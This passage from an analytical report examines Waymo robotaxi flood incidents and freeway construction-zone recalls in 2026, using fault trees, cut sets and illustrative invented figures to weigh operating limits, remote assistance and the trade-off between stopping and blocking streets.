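3. Near Mechanicsville, it got stuck under a bridge. Cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but the Waymo had chosen the right lane, which held more water. An agent reversed it out again.

In the first case, the car's attempt at a safe stop took it into the water, so a place to pull over needs the same check for flooding as the road ahead. In the second, the car did not slow down, unlike the one in San Antonio, although the only evidence for its speed is a passenger's impression. A missed detection or an underestimate of the depth would explain this better than a rule to slow down and continue. Under the bridge, the traffic in the left lane was evidence about the depth there, and the ADS either did not use it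 or gave it too little weight.

Waymo told the newspaper that the storm was "unpredicted" and rapid. That may explain the first incident, but it is a weaker explanation for the next two. By then, a Waymo agent had reversed a car out of floodwater, so the company had evidence of flooding in that part of the city even without a weather alert. Ending the trip would have left Knudsen at a flooded car park in a storm, so continuing may have seemed the smaller risk, but the car then needed a route that avoided low ground.

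The streets may also have been outside the scope of the recall, which concerned higher-speed roads, but the newspaper does not give their speed limits. If they were slow city streets, the interim remedy may not have covered them, and the cars had a problem with water that the recall did not describe. Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

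### Trigger, delay and cars already on the road

A closure keeps a car out of a flood only if

*t*<sub>signal</sub> + *d* + *c* < *t*<sub>flood</sub>

where *t*<sub>signal</sub> is the time at which the trigger responds, *d* the delay before the closure reaches the cars, *c* the time that a car already on the road needs to leave it, and *t*<sub>flood</sub> the time at which the water makes the road untraversable.

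Suppose the Connector became impassable at 5:00. A closure that waited for the 5:16 warning would have come 16 minutes too late, even if *d* and *c* were zero. FOX 5 Atlanta reports that a nearly stationary thunderstorm had developed over the West End by 4:49. If that storm had triggered the closure, *d* and *c* could have totaled up to 11 minutes. If the road instead became impassable at 5:32, a closure triggered by the warning would have had 16 minutes to take effect.

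The flood tree has only one event for a limit that comes too late, and none for a car that obeys a closure but is still inside the closed area when the water arrives. The expanded branch is:

- No operating limit keeps the car off the lane (OR)
  - *L*<sub>1</sub>: no limit covers the condition
  - A limit covers the condition but takes effect too late (OR)
    - *L*<sub>2a</sub>: the trigger responds too late
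    - *L*<sub>2b</sub>: the trigger responds in time but the closure reaches the car too late
  - *L*<sub>3</sub>: a limit is in force but the car does not obey it
  - *L*<sub>4</sub>: the car obeys the limit but meets the water before it can leave the closed area

The branch now has five basic events instead of three, which raises the number of minimal cut sets from 18 to 30.

Waymo's statement that its triggers had not yet taken effect is consistent with both *L*<sub>2a</sub> and *L*<sub>2b</sub>. The company's records would be enough to determine which occurred if they include when each trigger responded and when the closure reached the car. Faster transmission to the cars would correct *L*<sub>2b</sub> but would not help if the warning came after the water.

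*L*<sub>4</sub> matters whenever an operator pauses its service, because a pause stops new rides but the cars already on the road still have to drive somewhere. The cars that needed recovery in San Antonio and Atlanta were both empty, and Waymo did not report whether they were going to a passenger, a parking place or a depot.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also asked how a car would respond to a road flooded by something other than weather, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. A weather control would not respond to a burst main, so the car would depend on its own ability to stop.

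### The pauses, and what can set one off

Waymo paused its Atlanta service after one of its cars was caught in the flood. In Texas it paused service earlier, because of "forecasted severe weather", according to AP (2026). AccuWeather counted six cities with paused service: Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Claims Journal (2026). Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week, according to a later report in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA told TechCrunch it was in touch with Waymo about the Atlanta flood.

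Waymo had paused service because of flood warnings before the recall. In December 2025 it stopped service in San Francisco, citing the "critical severity" of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The San Antonio car was still driving on a day with two warnings at the middle threat level. Waymo may have paused only for the most severe warnings, or the car may have reached the water before the warnings came.

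An operator can choose among several signals, and each misses some floods:

| What closes the road | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent change to the map | It cannot come too late | Roads that nobody listed |
| A forecast of severe storms | It can give hours of notice | Storms that nobody forecast |
| Heavy rain on radar or gauges | It can come before an official warning | Floods from upstream or a burst main |
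| An official flash flood warning | It reflects a forecaster's judgement | Water that rises before the warning |
| A report from a car that has met water | It works whatever the cause | The first car |

Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were only one of its inputs. Combining several signals covers more floods but also closes roads on more days without a flood. Pausing service based on a forecast causes the most unnecessary disruption, since it can suspend service across a whole city for a storm that goes elsewhere.

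A rain threshold also depends on the state of the drains. Rain that a clear drain would carry away can flood the same street when leaves block the drain, as happened in Atlanta. A threshold based on earlier storms might therefore have been too high that afternoon.

### The limits that California approved

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* sets out the ODD that California's Department of Motor Vehicles most recently approved on 21 November 2025. The ODD includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all times of day. The document also includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions", excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road, and does not mention flooding.

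Read literally, this ODD includes a flooded 40 mph road in heavy rain. Kröger and Brettin likewise class flooding as a change in conditions that can stop a car inside its ODD, not as a way of leaving the ODD. If the same text applied in San Antonio, the car would not have broken a written weather limit by driving there. Driving there could still have been an ODD-handling failure if Waymo should have written such a limit.

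The statement also lets Waymo restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather, by adjusting what it calls dynamic operating parameters. For example, Waymo could impose a closure during flash flood warnings. It can impose such restrictions within hours, but the statement does not list the ones in force or the amount of rain that triggers them. The statement applies only to California, so it does not show what limits Waymo had set in Texas or Georgia.

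Waymo designed the ADS to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if the car meets conditions outside these parameters. The car first has to detect that it is outside them, and some limits are easier to check than others. It can get its position, the type of road and the speed limit from its map, receive a message that a road is closed, and estimate roughly how hard it is raining. But it cannot reliably measure the depth of water ahead, so a rule against entering water deeper than 20 centimetres is hard to apply from a distance. The car can easily follow a rule against using a certain road during a flash flood warning, but the warning is only an indirect indication of how deep the water is.

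### Monitoring the ODD while driving

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines such checking as a true-or-false test of whether the conditions that the car's sensors measure satisfy its ODD specification. It also notes that methods of measuring those conditions remain largely unstandardized. But if the specification allows all rain and has no limit on floodwater, the result on a flooded road is "true" even with perfect sensors.

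*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats departures from the ODD as inevitable on open roads. To handle one safely, the system must determine the conditions correctly, recognise that they lie outside its ODD, and respond by stopping safely. The paper's example is an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The starting template for its safety argument contains only the first two requirements, and the engineers add the third later. A missing stopping rule in San Antonio (*P*<sub>1</sub>) would be a similar omission.

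The same work proposes measuring how often the truck misses heavy snow and how often a triggered safe stop succeeds. If the truck misses snow too often, engineers can improve its sensors or narrow its ODD. For floods, a fleet would also have to record where each stop ended. The stop in the flooded church car park would count as a failure, even though the car had left the road as intended.

A monitor that checks only present conditions reacts after the car has left its ODD. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a system that forecasts the relevant conditions several steps ahead. It issues a standard warning when the probability of leaving the ODD exceeds one threshold and a critical warning when that probability exceeds a higher one. The warnings were meant for a human driver, but a driverless fleet could stop sending cars into an area at the lower threshold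 and bring out those already there at the higher one. This would address *L*<sub>4</sub> as well as late triggers.

The limits can also depend on the car's own condition. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed changing a stored description of the ODD during a drive to match what the system can still do after a failure. The same idea applies when rain weakens the sensors. If a car can recognise water only within 45 metres, the earlier stopping-distance calculation gives a maximum speed of about 34 mph, so the car could avoid faster roads or slow down on them.

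*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that leaves its ODD without noticing. The car may still drive normally but be unable to make a safe stop, so if something then fails, stopping safely may depend on luck. A robotaxi in a storm could be in this state if it still follows its lane well but every place to pull over is under water.

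### The control room as a second barrier

Remote staff may still be able to help if the car does not respond correctly. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues analysed this for a generic robotaxi fleet in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, a 2022 paper for the risk assessment conference PSAM 16. They used an event sequence diagram, which follows a trip forwards through a series of yes-or-no events, and a fault tree for one of those events.

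The example is a car driving to its destination without passengers. Something may interrupt the trip, such as a breach of the ODD limits. The ADS is then the first barrier and should choose and carry out a fallback. If it does not, and there is enough time, an operator in the fleet operations centre should send the right command. The possible outcomes range from a completed trip to a risk of collision. For floods, an analyst would have to add outcomes in which the car stalls in water or floats away.

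The fault tree's top event is that the operator fails to detect and plan a fallback that the car needs. Correa-Jullian and colleagues trace it to two groups of causes. The connection may fail without the car's self-diagnosis detecting it. Or the operator may have a connection but fail to act correctly because of a misjudgement, a departure from procedure, or uninformative data from the car. An undetected fault in the perception system can make the data uninformative.

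That fault can defeat both barriers. If the software labels floodwater as wet road, the ADS does not begin a fallback, and the status it sends to the operations centre shows nothing unusual. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would then underestimate the chance that both barriers fail, as it did for the two brake circuits with a shared supply. Live camera images reduce this dependence, because a person might recognise water that the software missed, but only if somebody is watching that car at that moment.

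A storm can also overload the remote operators. Kröger and Brettin studied private cars, but their description of the job also applies to a fleet. After a long period with little to do, an operator may have to support several vehicles at once, possibly with incomplete data, and Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely. In a flood, many cars may request help within minutes. Knudsen's car first gave her an estimate of 54 minutes for roadside support.

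Kröger and Brettin discuss European Union rules that let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after the system or an operator confirms that what caused it is gone. These rules do not apply in Atlanta, but under a similar rule, the agent who reversed Knudsen's car out of the car park would have had to decide whether the cause was the water in the car park, which the car had left, or the continuing flooding in the area.

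Correa-Jullian and colleagues simplified their diagram by allowing only one interruption per trip, but Knudsen's ride had three. They acknowledge that static diagrams like theirs represent changing hazards poorly, and that they lacked data on how likely the failures are. An analyst could restart the diagram each time the car resumes its trip, but would have to raise the probability of meeting water, because the car would be starting again in a storm that had already flooded its route.

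## June to November 2026, after the software changed

On 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing a different failure in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo changed its software for closed freeways in June and, according to CultureMap San Antonio, had updated its flood software by September. Corrections like these can fail to eliminate the branch of the fault tree they target, or eliminate it but make another accident more likely.

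### The freeway recall as an OR gate

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, according to the July report on recall 26E035 that NHTSA published. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes that were under construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month. He remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up".

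Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June it decided to recall the ADS in 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Waymo reported that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because the ADS wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

The output of an OR gate also occurs when both inputs do, so the gate represents "and/or" exactly:

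- *F*: the car drives at speed in a closed freeway lane (AND)
  - *Z*: a closure lies on the car's path, and no operating limit keeps the car away from it
  - The car enters the closed lane (OR)
    - *U*: the ADS does not recognise the closure in time
    - *H*: the ADS recognises the closure but ranks avoiding another hazard above it
  - *K*: the car does not slow down after entering

In Boolean notation, *F* = *Z*(*U* + *H*)*K*.

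The Phoenix events belong under *U*, because Waymo wrote that those cars did not recognise the signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo gave both causes but did not say which applied to which car. A car cannot rank a closure it has not recognised, so *U* and *H* can hardly both be true of one car at the same moment. Either the cause differed from car to car, or the software recognised part of the scene, such as the cones, but not that they closed the lane.

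Waymo did not name the other hazards. One might have been a slow vehicle ahead, which a car could avoid by steering into the empty lane behind the cones. A driving policy that usually favors moving into empty space would then have led the car into the closed lane.

### What each part of the remedy depends on

The OR gate calls for two corrections, one for *U* and one for *H*. Waymo listed six in its July report:

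| Part of the remedy | Event it acts on | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operational changes that identify planned construction zones | *Z* | Somebody planned the closure and Waymo learned of it |
| Better recognition of construction zones | *U* | The zone resembles those that the engineers prepared for |
| Higher priority for construction zones | *H* | The ADS has recognised the zone |
| Lower speed inside a zone | *K* | The ADS detects that it may be in one |
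| Better response to emergency vehicles | *K* | The ADS detects that it may be in a construction zone |
| More remote assistance inside a zone | *K* | Remote staff learn that the car is there |

Slowing down inside the zone depends on much the same recognition as staying out, so the two safeguards can fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the updated car overlooks 5% of closures and fails to slow down in 10% of the zones where engineers place it for a test. If the two failures were independent, the car would overlook and drive at speed through 0.5% of closures. But if a car that misses the cones also misses the workers and barriers behind them 80% of the time, the figure is 4%. Waymo would need the real percentages to know how much protection the lower speed adds.

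Waymo installed the new software from 16 to 29 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

### California's freeway order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) gives these dates. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, and made the order public on 17 November.

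The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work. It said the latest incidents came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

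Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume. It suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too, and told CBS News it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

The order makes *Z* false in the freeway tree, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever its software would do there. The interim flood remedy worked similarly, by reducing the number of floods the cars encountered.

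Two days after the DMV made the order public, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and that Waymo said it was still working on the remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car enthusiasts' account of the filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

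If that count is right, Waymo had 11 incidents in 40 days after the remedy, compared with the 13 in 38 days that it listed in its July report. The remedy may still have helped, because the fleet was larger by the autumn, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for part of the spring, and its spring list was incomplete, since Waymo also referred to "other events". Comparing the two periods properly would require knowing how many closures the cars had passed correctly.

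The June remedy therefore did not eliminate this branch of the fault tree. The public accounts do not establish which event in the branch could still occur, and Waymo referred only to "unusual circumstances". The cars may still have overlooked some closures or given them too low a priority, or a later software release may have introduced a new cause.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Because the cars share their software, these failures were probably not independent. The system could protect the other cars if it detected that the first had entered a closed lane and warned the fleet before the next one arrived.

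### Closures without cones

The car on Interstate 280 encountered a different kind of closure, a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a traffic break as patrol cars with their lights on weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Officers may do this to clear debris or an accident farther on. There are no cones, and no operator can enter the closure on a map in advance.

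In the July report, Waymo wrote that its remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise open freeway does not meet that condition. A fault tree analyst would show the improvement as a barrier that works only under that condition, then look for cases where the condition is false. This check could have revealed the gap before November.

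Waymo's other November recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, according to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. The software had not retained the officer's signal, much as the Uber car's software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November.

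In November, NHTSA also began to examine whether the update from an earlier recall, in 2025, had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. In the school bus tree, a diamond beside the priority rule stood for causes that nobody had described, and some of the new cases may belong there.

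### Whether Waymo has filed a final flood remedy

When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall on 11 May, it marked the report "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. NHTSA appears to have published no newer report on recall 26E026 than the one of 6 May, in which Waymo described only the interim remedy. Waymo may have filed an amendment that is not yet public. For the construction zones, by contrast, it filed an amended report on 2 July, three weeks after its first.

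News reports do not make clear what software changes Waymo had made for floods. Campbell wrote that Waymo had issued a software update for floods before its car got stuck in Atlanta in May, but at that time the recall report listed only weather limits and map changes. CultureMap San Antonio reported a software update by September but did not link it to the recall. In late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* still described Waymo's response as tighter weather limits and a promise of further software safeguards.

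An amended report would have to explain whether Waymo corrected its policy, so that the cars now stop for possibly untraversable water on all roads, or only made them recognise water sooner. In the second case, the fault that let the San Antonio car continue might still be there. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell which stopping rule the cars were following when the next large storm came.

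### The storm of 18 November in San Francisco

On Wednesday 18 November, 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as the city normally gets in all of November. The news site Infobae reports that the heaviest rain came in the morning and overwhelmed the drains. Waymo had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused the service at about 11 am, after some cars had stopped in the water.

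Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five immobile Waymos on flooded streets. One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard at Industrial Street, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The car on Oak Street had stopped in the lane with the least water, blocking the best way through.

Amy Gutiérrez was riding in a Waymo that stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. Waymo's staff took half an hour to move the car remotely into the right lane, while other drivers honked. While the service was paused, some cars without passengers still drove to charging stations during the night. Waymo resumed the service on Thursday.

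These stops may be a sign of new software that makes the cars more cautious. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggests that Waymo chose to have its cars stop when in doubt, but this is an inference from the cars' behaviour. Campbell asked Waymo about the stalled cars but did not report an answer.

The old software might have stopped in the same places. The flood recall concerned higher-speed roads, and under all three policy explanations for San Antonio, a car on a slower street would stop for water it rated as possibly untraversable. A Waymo had already stopped beside a puddle in Austin in early May. Somebody would have to run both versions of the software on the same flooded street to show that the rule had changed.

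The freeway order may also have contributed to the stranding. It had kept Waymo's Californian cars on surface streets since 11 November, and some of those streets flood. Bayshore Boulevard runs close to Route 101, but the reports do not give the stranded car's route, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it would otherwise have been on the freeway.

### A second tree, for blocked streets

The stops in San Francisco need a separate fault tree. Its top event is that the car stays stopped in a lane of a flooded street for more than five minutes and holds up traffic. The five-minute limit is arbitrary, but without one, every brief hesitation would count.

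- *J*: the car blocks a flooded street (AND)
  - *Q*: the car reaches a flooded stretch, because no operating limit kept it away
  - The car stays in the lane (OR)
    - *M*: it drives into the water and the water disables it
    - The ADS stops the car and nothing clears the lane in time (AND)
      - *V*: the ADS commands a stop because of the water
      - *X*: the ADS finds no way to turn round or leave the lane
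      - *Y*: remote staff do not move the car in time

To keep the tree small, it leaves out stops for other reasons, such as a stalled car in front. In Boolean notation,

*J* = *Q*(*M* + *VXY*)

and the minimal cut sets are *QM* and *QVXY*.

The car at Fell and Masonic fits the longer one, if it stopped because of the water. Remote staff eventually moved it, so the water had not disabled it. The car on Bayshore Boulevard was described as "disabled", which suggests *M*, although a reporter might use that word for any car that is not moving. If the water did disable that car, the car had driven into water that was too deep, and the flood tree's top event probably occurred there too.

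The stop command has opposite effects in the two fault trees, so a rule that makes the car stop more often lowers the risk of entering deep water but can raise the risk of blocking a street.

### How a safer rule can block more streets

Suppose 100 cars each reach a flooded stretch of road during a storm, and the water is impassable for 10 of them. Under a rule to slow down and continue, those 10 cars enter the water, get stuck and block the street, while the other 90 get through.

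Suppose the detector is perfect, and all 100 cars that reach the water stop before entering it. If 70 of them turn round or pull over by themselves, and remote staff clear half of the other 30 in time, the remaining 15 block the street. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes. All the numbers are invented.

| What the cars and operator do | Cars in untraversable water | Cars blocking a street |
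|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | 10 | 10 |
| Stop for all water | 0 | 15 |
| Stop, but remote staff clear only 6 of the 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Stop, and 90 cars find their own way out | 0 | 5 |
| Stop, after withdrawing four-fifths of the fleet | 0 | 3 |

In this example, the stopping rule causes more blockages than the old rule if

P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) > *u*

where *u* is the share of flooded stretches that are untraversable. In the second row, the left side is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and *u* is 0.10. In a light storm with many puddles and little deep water, *u* is small, so a cautious fleet will probably block more streets than a reckless one would. In a severe flood, stopping can reduce both kinds of accident at once.

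Ten cars in deep water are usually worse than 15 that hold up traffic, so the stopping rule may be right even when it blocks more streets. But blocking a street can be serious. During a power cut in December 2025, a stopped Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mayor Daniel Lurie told Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about it by text message, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He sent five messages in three hours about cars in the way. There was no flood that day, but the branch of the new fault tree in which a car stops and nothing clears the lane would look much the same.

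When needless stops do more harm, engineers raise the threshold for stopping, and more cars enter water of uncertain depth. An operator can avoid this by making each stop less harmful. If a stopped car is out of the lane within a minute, engineers can keep the low threshold that protects it from floods.

### Ways to keep the street open

A car that stops earlier has more choices. From 25 mph it needs about 26 metres to stop, on the earlier assumptions about delay and braking. If the last side street before the flood is 40 metres from the water, the car has to recognise the flood from 66 metres to stop at that corner and turn off. Stopping before a junction would also keep it open, whereas the car at Oak and Cole blocked the junction. But water is harder to identify from farther away, so the car must decide with less information. It would make more detours around harmless puddles, but a detour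 does less harm than a blocked lane.

Turning round also makes *X* less likely, but only if the car acts quickly. Once other vehicles line up behind it, the car cannot reverse or make a three-point turn. On a one-way street, it has no legal way back at all. Engineers would therefore need a rule that the car starts the manoeuvre within seconds of deciding not to cross, instead of waiting in place for advice.

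How quickly remote staff can clear a car depends on how many others are waiting. If 20 cars need help at the same time, each takes six minutes, and four people are on duty, the last cars are clear after 30 minutes. With only ten cars on the road, the last are clear after 18 minutes. Gutiérrez's delay came from repeated failed attempts, which more staff might not have prevented. Remote staff may need better tools for moving a car through shallow water, or a nearby crew to drive it away.

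Withdrawing the fleet is the only one of these measures that makes both top events less likely whatever the stopping rule is. It makes *Q* less likely, and *Q* is in every cut set of the new tree. It also reduces exposure in the flood tree. But the operator has to withdraw the cars before the water arrives. On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance but ended the service only after streets had flooded, and at least five cars became stuck.

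| Measure | Car enters untraversable water | Car blocks a street | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | Less likely | Less likely, if there is a side street | More detours around harmless water |
| Turn round | No direct effect | Less likely | Traffic closes in behind the car |
| Faster remote help | Less likely only if staff learn of the water before the car enters | Less likely | Many cars need help at once |
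| Withdraw on a forecast | Less likely | Less likely | No service, even if the storm misses the city |

### The pause before the next storm

Five days later, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, Waymo stopped its entire Bay Area service because of "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year.

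A forecast is a good trigger for pausing service when the flooding is tidal. The tides follow the position of the moon, so the city knew well in advance that they would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. It could not have had that much warning of a cloudburst like the one in Atlanta. The pause was also less disruptive than usual because officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

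Lurie said his administration had been talking with Waymo about the forecast for days and added, "we appreciate their decision". Waymo said it was keeping the roads clear for emergency crews and that operating responsibly meant "knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times. In these statements, neither explained why the cars had stopped the week before or said whether Waymo would correct the cause. Cars parked in depots also provide no evidence of how their software now handles water.

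Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can also make such decisions by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Manufacturers whose cars do not comply risk permit restrictions or suspension. Declaring a zone around a flooded district would make *Q* less likely for cars outside it. Cars already inside must leave, which is difficult for a car stopped at the water's edge with traffic behind it.
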